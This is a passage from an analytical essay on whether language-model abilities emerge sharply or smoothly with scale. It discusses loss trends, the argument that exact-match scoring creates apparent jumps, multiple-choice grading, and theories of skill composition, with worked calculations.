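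A second option is to specify the prediction method in the definition. Wei and colleagues' clause about extrapolation can be read this way, so that an ability is emergent if extrapolating the same score from smaller models fails to predict it. The ability would then remain emergent even if fine-tuning or mass sampling successfully predicted it, since those methods use different information. This definition is more stable, but it no longer has much to do with surprise. Whether a given extrapolation method fails on a given set of scores depends on the shape of the curve and the spacing of the models, so the criterion is related to sharpness.

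One could also require that no method could have predicted the ability. Nobody has shown this for any language model ability, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a failed forecast rules out only the methods people have tried. I think the first option is closest to the concern of Ganguli and colleagues, which was what developers know when they release a model. That knowledge depends on the developer and the date.

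### Loss that sped up

All of this assumes that loss, at least, is predictable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports measurements that cast some doubt on that assumption. They concern log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt it as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards.

The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. (A base model has been through only pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text.) Two days later, the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical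 (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year, and then grew at a rate of about 17% a year. Someone who had extended the earlier line in January 2026 would have been badly wrong within months.

This does not refute the scaling laws, because the horizontal axis is time. A scaling law relates loss to scale, so testing one would take a chart with training compute on that axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's data plotted in that way. Without compute figures one can still work out what the law would require. Take the usual form with compute C in place of parameters, L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α, and let compute grow steadily. The speed at which loss falls is then

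speed of fall = α × g × excess loss

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of compute. As the excess loss shrinks, so does the speed. With a fixed recipe and steady growth in compute, the curve should therefore have been flattening in 2026. Since excess loss cannot have leapt upwards at the bend, a sevenfold acceleration means that α × g became about seven times as large, or that the recipe changed.

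How surprising the bend is depends on how fast OpenAI's pretraining compute was growing before it. If compute had been tripling every year, its growth would have had to jump to about 2,400-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, a jump to a little over sixfold a year would be enough. An anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks something like the second case is true. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that the bend matches what was already public: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then a model of around March 2026, known as Spud, brought two years of research to fruition at once. The commenter offers this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming certainty. It does fit the earlier part of the data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI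 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Changes in the training recipe also matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on pairings of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At that budget, better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A scaling law fitted to a 2019 recipe would therefore underestimate the performance of a model built with a 2025 recipe.

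Part of the bend could still come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that the held-out sample is small, that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample is also all code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ganguli and colleagues' claim was about loss on a broad range of text, and a narrow sample can behave differently. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about test sets in general, that an aggregate gives a clean trend by averaging over dissimilar groups of text. But the choice of code may not matter much. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compares 19 models with public weights and finds that losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix correlate strongly, though less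 consistently on individual datasets.

The assumption that loss is predictable therefore holds only if the person predicting it knows the recipe and the compute and has run smaller models while tracking both. OpenAI's researchers may have predicted every point on their chart, but people outside the company could predict only from the dates of earlier models, so the loss itself surprised them.

### From loss to abilities

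The second claim in smooth general scaling, that better loss goes with better performance, has been challenged more since 2022. Developers now follow pretraining with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this stage. Accordingly, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which leaves open how strong the finished product will be. For example, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. The two models would therefore be at roughly the same point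 on the pretraining-loss axis that Du and colleagues propose for emergence.

Ivanov quantifies the drift across the 19 models, all of them reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula that uses only the base model's loss and the release date accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the pace of the best open models overall. Ivanov fitted the formula to existing models, so its accuracy on future ones is unknown. The result still supports Ganguli and colleagues on general capability, which follows loss closely once one allows for the release date.

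An index of many benchmarks is itself an average, however, so it doesn't show when a model will first manage a particular task. Mowshowitz quotes a reaction to OpenAI's chart from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A claim about everyone on Earth is hard to check, and the forecast by Hu and colleagues shows that people can sometimes predict when a single, well-chosen ability will appear. But a forecaster who had known the loss of every large model on OpenAI's chart beforehand would still have needed a separate way to work out what each model could do.

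## Whether the threshold lies in the model or in the measure

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between two neighbouring model sizes. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo define "emergent abilities" as changes in a model's outputs that are both sharp and unpredictable as scale grows. They do not dispute results like GPT-3's, but they argue that the models may be improving steadily and that the researcher's choice of score produces the jump.

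### How exact match can make a jump

For a task such as addition, the argument runs as follows. (L here is the number of tokens in the answer, not the loss.)

1. As models grow, their loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly, so the probability p that they give to the correct token rises smoothly.
2. Exact match counts an answer as right only if all L tokens are right.
3. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.
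4. When L is large, p^L stays near zero until p is close to 1, and then rises steeply.
5. Therefore, a steep exact-match curve does not show that anything in the models changed steeply.

The table works this out for an answer of ten tokens.

| p | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

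A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 makes four-fifths fewer token errors, but it still gets about two answers in three wrong. At 0.5 it gets one answer in a thousand right, so a test with a hundred questions will probably record a score of zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo therefore name small test sets as a second cause of apparent jumps, and too few large models on the curve as a third. Their preferred alternative to exact match is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. This distance is close to the values in the third column of the table and falls in proportion to the error rate.

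They concede in a footnote that the independence assumption in step 3 is false. For a single question, the multiplication is exact if each probability is conditional on the correct tokens before it. It becomes inaccurate when one average p is used for many different tokens and questions. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half. It will get about 45% of the answers right, but the formula predicts 5% from the average of 0.745. The accuracy of a model that has mastered only some questions will therefore rise above near zero earlier than the formula implies.

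Step 1 also needs more than smoothness, because the loss has to fall fast enough. If the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with positive constants c and α, then

exact match ≈ exp(−L × (c / N)^α)

In this formula, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper, because multiplying by L has the same effect as raising c. The steepness depends only on α. For overall loss, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* cites exponents of roughly 1/20 to 1/10. With α at 0.1, raising exact match from 1% to 90% would take more than a 10¹⁶-fold increase in parameters, which is too gradual to call a jump. The very abrupt curve in a Stanford reading group's slides on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (March 2026) uses an α of 10.

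GPT-3's addition scores fit the formula well, with an exponent between these extremes. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy follows the same power law as the loss per token. It is 4.61 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model (1% accuracy), 2.53 at 13 billion (8%) and 0.22 at 175 billion (80%). The exponent is about 0.91 between the first two models and 0.93 between the last two. Extending the trend from the two smaller models gives a forecast of 79% for the largest, far closer to the actual 80% than forecasts from straight lines through the accuracy or the log-odds. This calculation was done after the fact from three rounded scores, and the rounding of the 1% alone could move the forecast anywhere between 71% and 87%.

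The fit supports Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, because the leap from 8% to 80% lies on a smooth trend. But the fitted exponent of 0.9 is roughly ten times the exponent for overall loss, and scoring by exact match did not create that difference. GPT-3 models improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general, and their argument doesn't explain why.

### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and images

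Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match jumped at the largest model, while the edit distance of the same outputs improved steadily. With more test questions, every model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

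These were real predictions, and they were correct. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because edit distance could have jumped anywhere in the 26-fold size gap between the two largest models.

Most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so for BIG-Bench the three relied largely on published scores. At most five of the 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, exact match and multiple-choice grade (one point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability) accounted for more than 92% of the cases. To tell whether emergence is more common under these two metrics, we would also need to know what share of all tasks used them. If the share were about nine in ten, emergence would be about as common under them as under other metrics.

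Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which its multiple-choice grade jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score. For a two-option question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option. They also warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would look like jumps by chance even if none were real. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations, though they put the total at about a million.

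Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that classify handwritten digits improve gradually with size, but the curve becomes abrupt if a network earns a point only for getting ten digits out of ten right. Transformers that classify handwritten characters behaved similarly. For networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, counting only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off had the same effect. These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps reported in language models.

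"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer, its lead author, went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

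### When the loss bends too

Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation a year earlier. They noted in their survey that exact match on long answers may disguise "compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To test this, they plotted the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped. A falling loss where the score was flat would mean that small models were getting better at the task in a way the score missed, while a flat loss would mean they were not getting better.

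Loss fell on all six tasks as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, while their scores stayed close to chance. This is good evidence for step 1 of the argument. But Wei and colleagues could not use the falling loss to explain why the scores rose or to predict the scale at which they would. A falling loss may reach the level at which answers start to be correct, or it may flatten out first, and the small models' curves don't show where that level is.

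On the three tasks in which models write their own answers, the loss curve also has an "elbow" at the scale where the score takes off. In the later blog post, Wei singles out a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where a large kink in the loss breaks the earlier trend. This is a more serious problem for the mirage explanation than any jump in accuracy, because under that explanation cross-entropy should improve smoothly, and here it bends even without exact match. However, this is only one task, and the models in that family had different amounts of training data.

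Wei and colleagues also rescored three generative tasks with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap in words and phrases. The jumps stayed where they were. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth measure, which weakens this evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In their simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

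### Multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues point out that exact match over many tokens cannot explain jumps on MMLU, TruthfulQA and Word in Context, where the model only picks an option. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that multiple-choice grading is also discontinuous. On a two-option question, a model that raises the probability of the correct option from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no points to full points.

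Discontinuous grading can make the score on one question jump, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the answers switch from wrong to right at different model scales, the average rises gradually, however abrupt each switch is. The average rises steeply only if many answers switch at nearly the same scale, and discontinuous grading doesn't explain why they would.

In a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute within each family. On a set of hard science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they considered only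 how probability was divided among the listed options, the proportion fell to 40%. Grading the answers as right or wrong reduced it further.

The wrong options cause the loss of information. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if it all goes to one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every wrong option as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues had seen a sign of this in LaMDA, where the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller models and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose.

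The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. A measure can therefore smooth a curve without making a model's performance on particular questions easier to predict. The 2023 paper's repeated phrase "smooth, continuous, predictable" groups together properties that do not always occur together.

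### Whether partial credit measures the ability

Wei defends exact match with the example of a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants exactly 38, Wei argues, and although 37 may be closer than −2.591, any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo partly accept this, writing that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both are facts about the athlete, and which one matters depends on whether there is a hurdle to clear. Long arithmetic and computer programs have such hurdles, because one wrong digit or symbol can ruin the result. A translation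 with one clumsy word is still useful, so translation mostly has no such hurdle.

Jump height is also an easy measure to choose because everyone understands hurdling. But Barak observes that for many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, nobody knows the simpler components until a model has solved the task. A smooth measure found afterwards shows that there was a trend, but not that anyone could have followed it at the time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* adds that the measure must faithfully track the ability in question, and that it is unclear whether the proposed measures do.

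When sums are scored by edit distance, part of a smooth improvement curve may measure something other than addition. A model that learns only that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits will stop writing extra digits, which reduces its edit distance to the right answer. If it then learns to estimate the first digit, the distance shrinks again, even though the model has not learned to carry.

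Wei grants that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let people forecast the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence of this at the time. Hu and colleagues have since provided some by forecasting a model's code-writing performance. They measured the all-or-nothing success rate more finely, which is the second remedy that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommend. This avoids the problem of faithfulness because the measure stays the same.

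### Products of skills

Multiplying across skills can sharpen a curve, just as multiplying across tokens can. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images, to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data covered four of the eight combinations. The hardest test was a small blue triangle, which differs in at least two features from everything in the training data. Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each image, and the score was the product of their probabilities.

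On this score, the ability to draw small blue triangles appeared suddenly, at around the 40th pass through the training data. A score that credited each feature separately rose smoothly, as in the edit-distance result. But the separate curves for each feature show that the network learned shape and size well before it could reliably change the colour, and the lack of that one skill kept it from drawing the combination. Okawa and colleagues describe the smooth score as "deceptively suggesting" steady progress, and in this case the abrupt score better reflected what the network could do.

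They also offer a simple model. Suppose a task needs n skills, and a network has probability q of picking up each missing skill at every training step and never forgets one. After t steps, the probability that it has all of them is

P = (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

With q = 0.1, the probability of having one particular skill is 65% after 10 steps, 88% after 20 and 99% after 40. For a task that needs ten skills, the figures are 1%, 27% and 86%. The formula looks like p^L, but in p^L every token gradually becomes more likely to be right, whereas here a network either has a skill or lacks it. In any one run, the whole task becomes possible when the network acquires the last skill. Runs can differ by seed, and only the average over many of them is smooth. We therefore can't tell from a steep curve for a composed task whether the components improved gradually or abruptly.

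These are learning curves from small image models, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying them directly to large ones. Arora and Goyal apply a related multiplication to language models and skill tuples, which are sets of skills that a text requires together.

### The last step of a Korean puzzle

In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) looked for the product effect in long chains of reasoning. They generated 100 questions that draw on Korean culture. In half of them, the model has to find a date in the lunar calendar, which takes five steps. In the other half, it has to work out a person's zodiac animal from clues about age, such as university years and polite forms of speech, which takes up to seven steps.

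Son and colleagues tested 20 models and report that scores stay near zero up to 2 × 10²⁵ training FLOPs and then rise sharply. This threshold seems to be about ten times too high, because they place the rise between LG's EXAONE 3.5 model with 32 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion, and their own formula for compute gives less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for both.

GPT-4o graded the answers and marked the first wrong step in each, so Son and colleagues could count how many were still right after each step. They fitted a straight line to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict those of the top five. The predictions held at every intermediate step but failed at the last one. The researchers suggest that the jump at the last step came from errors accumulating over the steps rather than from a new ability, and they expect that splitting the task into smaller steps would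 reveal purely linear trends.

Their step-by-step results suggest the opposite. Errors accumulate at every step, so accumulation alone doesn't explain why the line would fail only at the end. We can also remove the effect of earlier errors by looking only at answers that were still right before the last step. For the 50 zodiac questions, three of the models compare as follows.

| Model | Right before the last step | Right after the last step |
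|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 (32 billion) | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 |

The three models reached the last step with similar numbers of correct answers but performed very differently on it, although it only requires dividing a birth year by 12 and matching the remainder to an animal. The lunar-date questions show a similar split. DeepSeek-V3 kept 16 of 20 answers through the final conversion to the lunar calendar, while OpenAI's o1-mini lost all 16 of its remaining answers. Earlier errors therefore don't explain the differences between these models.

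The numbers are small, GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the others, and the models come from different companies, so their scores don't show how a single training recipe scales. The straight line's failure is also less surprising than Son and colleagues suggest, because eight of the 20 models scored zero on the last zodiac step, and a line fitted mainly to scores at or near zero will predict little improvement. The study leaves open whether success at the last step rises suddenly or gradually with scale, but it is weak support for the claim that emergence is a mirage.

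### A limit set by depth

Changing the score cannot help if a network cannot compute the answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) describes a task of this kind. A prompt such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" requires the model to follow a chain of links back to a value. To prevent guessing, the test questions interleave several chains, and the model must answer without writing out its steps.

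A transformer processes text in layers, and in each layer every position can collect information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Muşat assumes, for simplicity, that a position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. Under these assumptions, the stretch of the chain that a position has information about can at most triple with each layer. The last position must connect the whole chain to answer, so a chain with D links needs at least log₃(2D) layers. Two layers can handle at most four links, and three layers at most thirteen. With five links, a two-layer network cannot reliably find the answer, regardless of its width or how the answer is scored.

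Muşat also trained 64 small transformers with one to eight layers on five-link chains, and scored them by mean squared error, a continuous measure. Later links needed more layers. But the networks learned the task only if training also rewarded them for the intermediate links. Without that reward, no network of any depth learned even three-link chains.

Muşat calls the theorem a "very strong counterargument" to the mirage claim. The theorem refutes the thesis that every threshold comes from the measure, a thesis that Schaeffer's public remarks suggest but the 2023 paper disclaims. It does not explain the thresholds that Wei and colleagues collected. Even the smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers, enough under the bound for chains of more than 250,000 links. The bound is only a minimum, and real networks may need many more layers, but nobody has shown that the smaller GPT-3 models failed because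 they had too few. The limit applies only when a model answers immediately. A model that writes down each intermediate value can read it back and follow the chain one link at a time, which is one reason chain-of-thought prompting can help.

### What the argument refutes

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that a steep exact-match curve does not establish a steep change in the models. Calling a jump a "phase transition", as the 2022 survey did, requires evidence that does not depend on an all-or-nothing score, such as the kink in LaMDA's transliteration loss or a proof like Muşat's. There is no such evidence for GPT-3's arithmetic, and the published scores are consistent with smooth improvement.

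The threshold account's definition still holds, because it mentions neither steepness nor a mechanism. A model that gets 1 sum in 100 right cannot do a bookkeeper's addition, and one that gets 80 right comes much closer, even if p rose smoothly between them. However, the threshold may move or disappear under a different score. The argument also does little to improve forecasts for new tasks, since a forecaster must choose the right measure before the large model exists.

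## Gradual improvement in combinations of skills

If some apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers, something underlying them should improve smoothly. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive this smooth improvement from the scaling laws. They define emergence as correlated improvement on a broad range of language tasks as parameters and training data grow together. They hold that this improvement is gradual for most tasks, although it can look like a quick transition on a logarithmic axis, so they prefer the term "slow emergence".

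This definition has no cut-off and concerns many tasks at once, so three-digit addition could not be emergent in this sense by itself. The claim that "most tasks" improve gradually is less certain than Arora and Goyal suggest when they call it generally accepted. Fewer than a third of BIG-Bench tasks improved smoothly in Wei and colleagues' classification, which Arora and Goyal cite. Arora and Goyal's mathematics doesn't depend on that claim, because it starts from the loss.

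### From loss to wrong answers

Arora and Goyal use the scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, for N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the floor, and the other two are the excess loss. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.11, of which 0.50 is excess. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss is 1.86 and the excess 0.25. The total has fallen by only 12%, which seems too little to explain why larger models behave so differently, but the excess has halved. According to Arora and Goyal, the excess is the part of the loss that reflects a model's misunderstandings.

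Their example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but readers know it means the councilmen. Suppose a multiple-choice question about who feared violence follows the text. If a model gives each group a probability of one half, its entire loss on the answer is excess loss, because a human reader has no doubt.

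Ordinary text doesn't contain such questions, so the theory adds them at test time and assumes that a model's average loss on them stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary text. The theory depends heavily on this assumption, which Arora and Goyal support by proving that if the excess loss at some position is ε, there is an artificial two-option question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But this bound falls more slowly than the assumption requires. When ε halves from 0.02 to 0.01, the theory needs errors to halve too, but the bound drops only from 20% to 14%. Arora and Goyal also concede that multiple-choice questions suit some skills badly, since a question about irony, for example, tends to include an option that explains the joke.

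### Skills, texts and competence

The theory treats language as a network that connects each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. Winograd's sentence would be connected to pronoun resolution, causal reasoning (because of the word "because") and knowledge about permits and demonstrations. In the basic version, every text requires the same number of skills, k, drawn at random from a fixed list.

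Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on questions about texts that require it. Competence on a skill tuple, such as a pair or a set of four, is the success rate on questions about texts that require every skill in the tuple. A wrong answer counts against all the skills the text requires, even if only one was at fault. If a text requires five skills, one error counts against five single skills and ten pairs. Arora and Goyal accept this harsh rule because it lets them avoid defining what a skill is or what combining skills involves.

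### What the theorem guarantees

If a model fails on 10% of texts, its errors could be concentrated in the texts for a few skills rather than affecting 10% of the texts for each skill. Nobody knows how the errors are distributed, so Arora and Goyal allow any distribution and ask how unevenly the errors could be spread over the skills.

Let θ be the fraction of texts on which the model fails. Assume that each text requires k skills drawn independently at random, and that there are far more texts than skills. Choose two numbers α and β with β > 1 and αβ < 1. The theorem requires a condition that can be written as

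H(θ) < k × θ × D(αβ ‖ α)

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) and D(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If the condition holds, then almost certainly at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ.

The left side measures how many different sets of texts the model could fail on. The right side measures how unlikely it is that a given set would affect a fraction α of the skills at β times the average rate. When the right side is larger, a random network will almost certainly contain no set that does this. A more general version allows some skills and texts to be more common than others, as long as no single text has much weight.

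Arora and Goyal get θ from the loss by counting a text as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. On a single question, this means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 61% or less. If the average loss per text is δ, at most a fraction 2δ of the texts can fail, so halving the excess loss halves the bound on θ.

### Twice as many skills at ten times the scale

Suppose each text requires eight skills, the model fails on 10% of texts (θ = 0.1), and we consider the 80% of skills the model performs best (α = 0.2). The condition holds for β just above 3.07, so each of those skills has an error rate of at most 31%. If ten times the parameters and data cut θ to 5%, the bound falls to 16%.

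For pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two by two at random. A joined text requires 16 skills, or eight random pairs, and has twice the average loss. If the larger model has half the loss of the smaller one, θ for the joined texts is again 10%. The calculation for pairs is then the same as for single skills and gives the same 31%. Repeating this for larger sets gives the following upper bounds on the error rate, which each hold for at least 80% of the skills or tuples.

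| Scale (parameters and data) | Texts failed (θ) | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 10 times | 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 100 times | 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Each tenfold increase in scale raises the guaranteed competence on tuples of 2k′ skills to the level previously guaranteed for tuples of k′ skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on adding skills to trained models, describes this rule in terms of parameters alone, with competence moving from k-tuples to 2k-tuples when parameters grow tenfold. But the data must grow as well. In the Chinchilla example above, ten times the parameters with unchanged data would cut the excess loss by only 17%. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each doubling of the tuple size takes about a hundred times the compute.

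Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills. Under this rule, after three tenfold increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be equally good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 10³² ways to pick eight skills in order, so the training data cannot have contained most of the combinations. Arora and Goyal see this as evidence against the view that models only repeat their training data, though they deduced it from their assumptions rather than observing it.

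The theory also predicts that models learn skills better from complex texts. With θ at 10%, the bound for the best 80% of single skills is 40% if texts require four skills each, 31% if they require eight and 24% if they require sixteen. This prediction holds only if loss falls equally fast on simple and complex texts, and Arora and Goyal say nobody had studied whether it does.

All these figures are upper limits on error, and an upper limit can fall smoothly while the error itself falls in steps. The theorem also exempts a fifth of the skills in this example without identifying them, so a particular skill could be missing at one scale and present at the next. The theory shows that a guarantee about most skills improves gradually, which is much weaker than showing that each skill does.

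### How realistic the assumptions are

Nobody has to write down the fixed list of skills, which makes it convenient but hard to check. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, came close to checking it by building tasks with known parts. One composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which combines putting a verb in its "-ing" form with writing in capitals. They followed 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed level. Of 76 composite cases, 54 emerged no earlier than their parts, 19 emerged before one of their parts, and three emerged before both.

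Those 22 exceptions show that the models did not have to master the parts, as tested, before the whole. Liu and colleagues say that their list of parts describes how they designed the tasks and may not match what happens inside the models. The skills a researcher names are evidently an imperfect guide to the ones a model uses. Liu and colleagues' results are also learning curves, whereas Arora and Goyal's theory compares models of different scales.

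The argument depends mainly on the assumption of random mixing. If every text draws its skills at random from the whole list, a model can't fail at a large share of skills without failing on a large share of texts. But in real text, certain skills tend to occur together. Suppose a specialised subject makes up 5% of all text and uses several hundred skills that appear nowhere else. A model could then fail at all of those skills while failing on only 5% of texts.

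Arora and Goyal respond by dividing text into clusters, such as news, science and code, and applying the theorem within each. This is reasonable, but they admit that the theory then cannot predict how fast loss falls within a cluster. For example, GPT-3 models improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general, so the Chinchilla law would have been a poor guide to when they would be able to add.

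The theory also assumes the scaling law, including its smoothness, without explaining why loss follows it. This lets Arora and Goyal avoid the hard problem of analysing training, but it means that "slow emergence" is partly assumed. They need only the law's general form, in which excess loss shrinks as a power of parameters and data, so different constants would change the factor of ten but not the pattern.

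### Whether combinations look sharp

Arora and Goyal write that competence on tuples of skills improves "almost as fast" as competence on single skills, which rules out a sharp rise in combined abilities. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, however, cites both their work and that of Okawa and colleagues as showing that an ability composed of smoothly improving skills will look emergent, because success on the ability is a product of success on each skill.

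The survey correctly describes Okawa and colleagues' product effect but wrongly attributes it to Arora and Goyal as well. If a text requires eight skills, and a model applies each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, then raising that probability from 80% to 99% raises success on whole texts from 17% to 92%. Improvement on the combination looks sharp compared with improvement on an isolated skill. But Arora and Goyal measure even single-skill competence on the eight-skill texts, so it also rises from 17% to 92%, as does competence on a pair of skills or on all eight.

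"Almost as fast" still implies a lag, since the guarantee for pairs of skills requires ten times the scale of the guarantee for single skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) also read the theory as predicting that the ability to combine skills grows only gradually with model size. Arora and Goyal co-wrote that paper, so this is good evidence of what they meant.

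### A rival network with a jump

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, by Nayak and Varshney, uses the theory to define emergence explicitly as an increase in the size of the largest skill tuple whose error rate is below a fixed maximum. With a maximum of one third, the guaranteed size in the table above is one skill at the starting scale, two at ten times that scale and four at a hundred times.

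Emergence in this sense has no phase transition, and Nayak and Varshney prefer a different model, which does produce a jump. In this model, a language model first learns concepts from texts and then acquires skills from the concepts. Skills are arranged in levels, and an advanced skill also requires certain skills from the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked once they have occurred together in the training data through enough different pairs of concepts. The decisive assumption is that links can be chained, so a language model that has seen enough text combining metaphor with irony, and irony with syllogism, can also combine metaphor with syllogism.

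A task is then possible if a path of links connects all the skills it needs. In a large random network, this becomes likely quite suddenly. As long as skills have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of small islands. Above that point, one large connected component appears, and the fraction γ of skills that belong to it satisfies

γ = 1 − exp(−c × γ)

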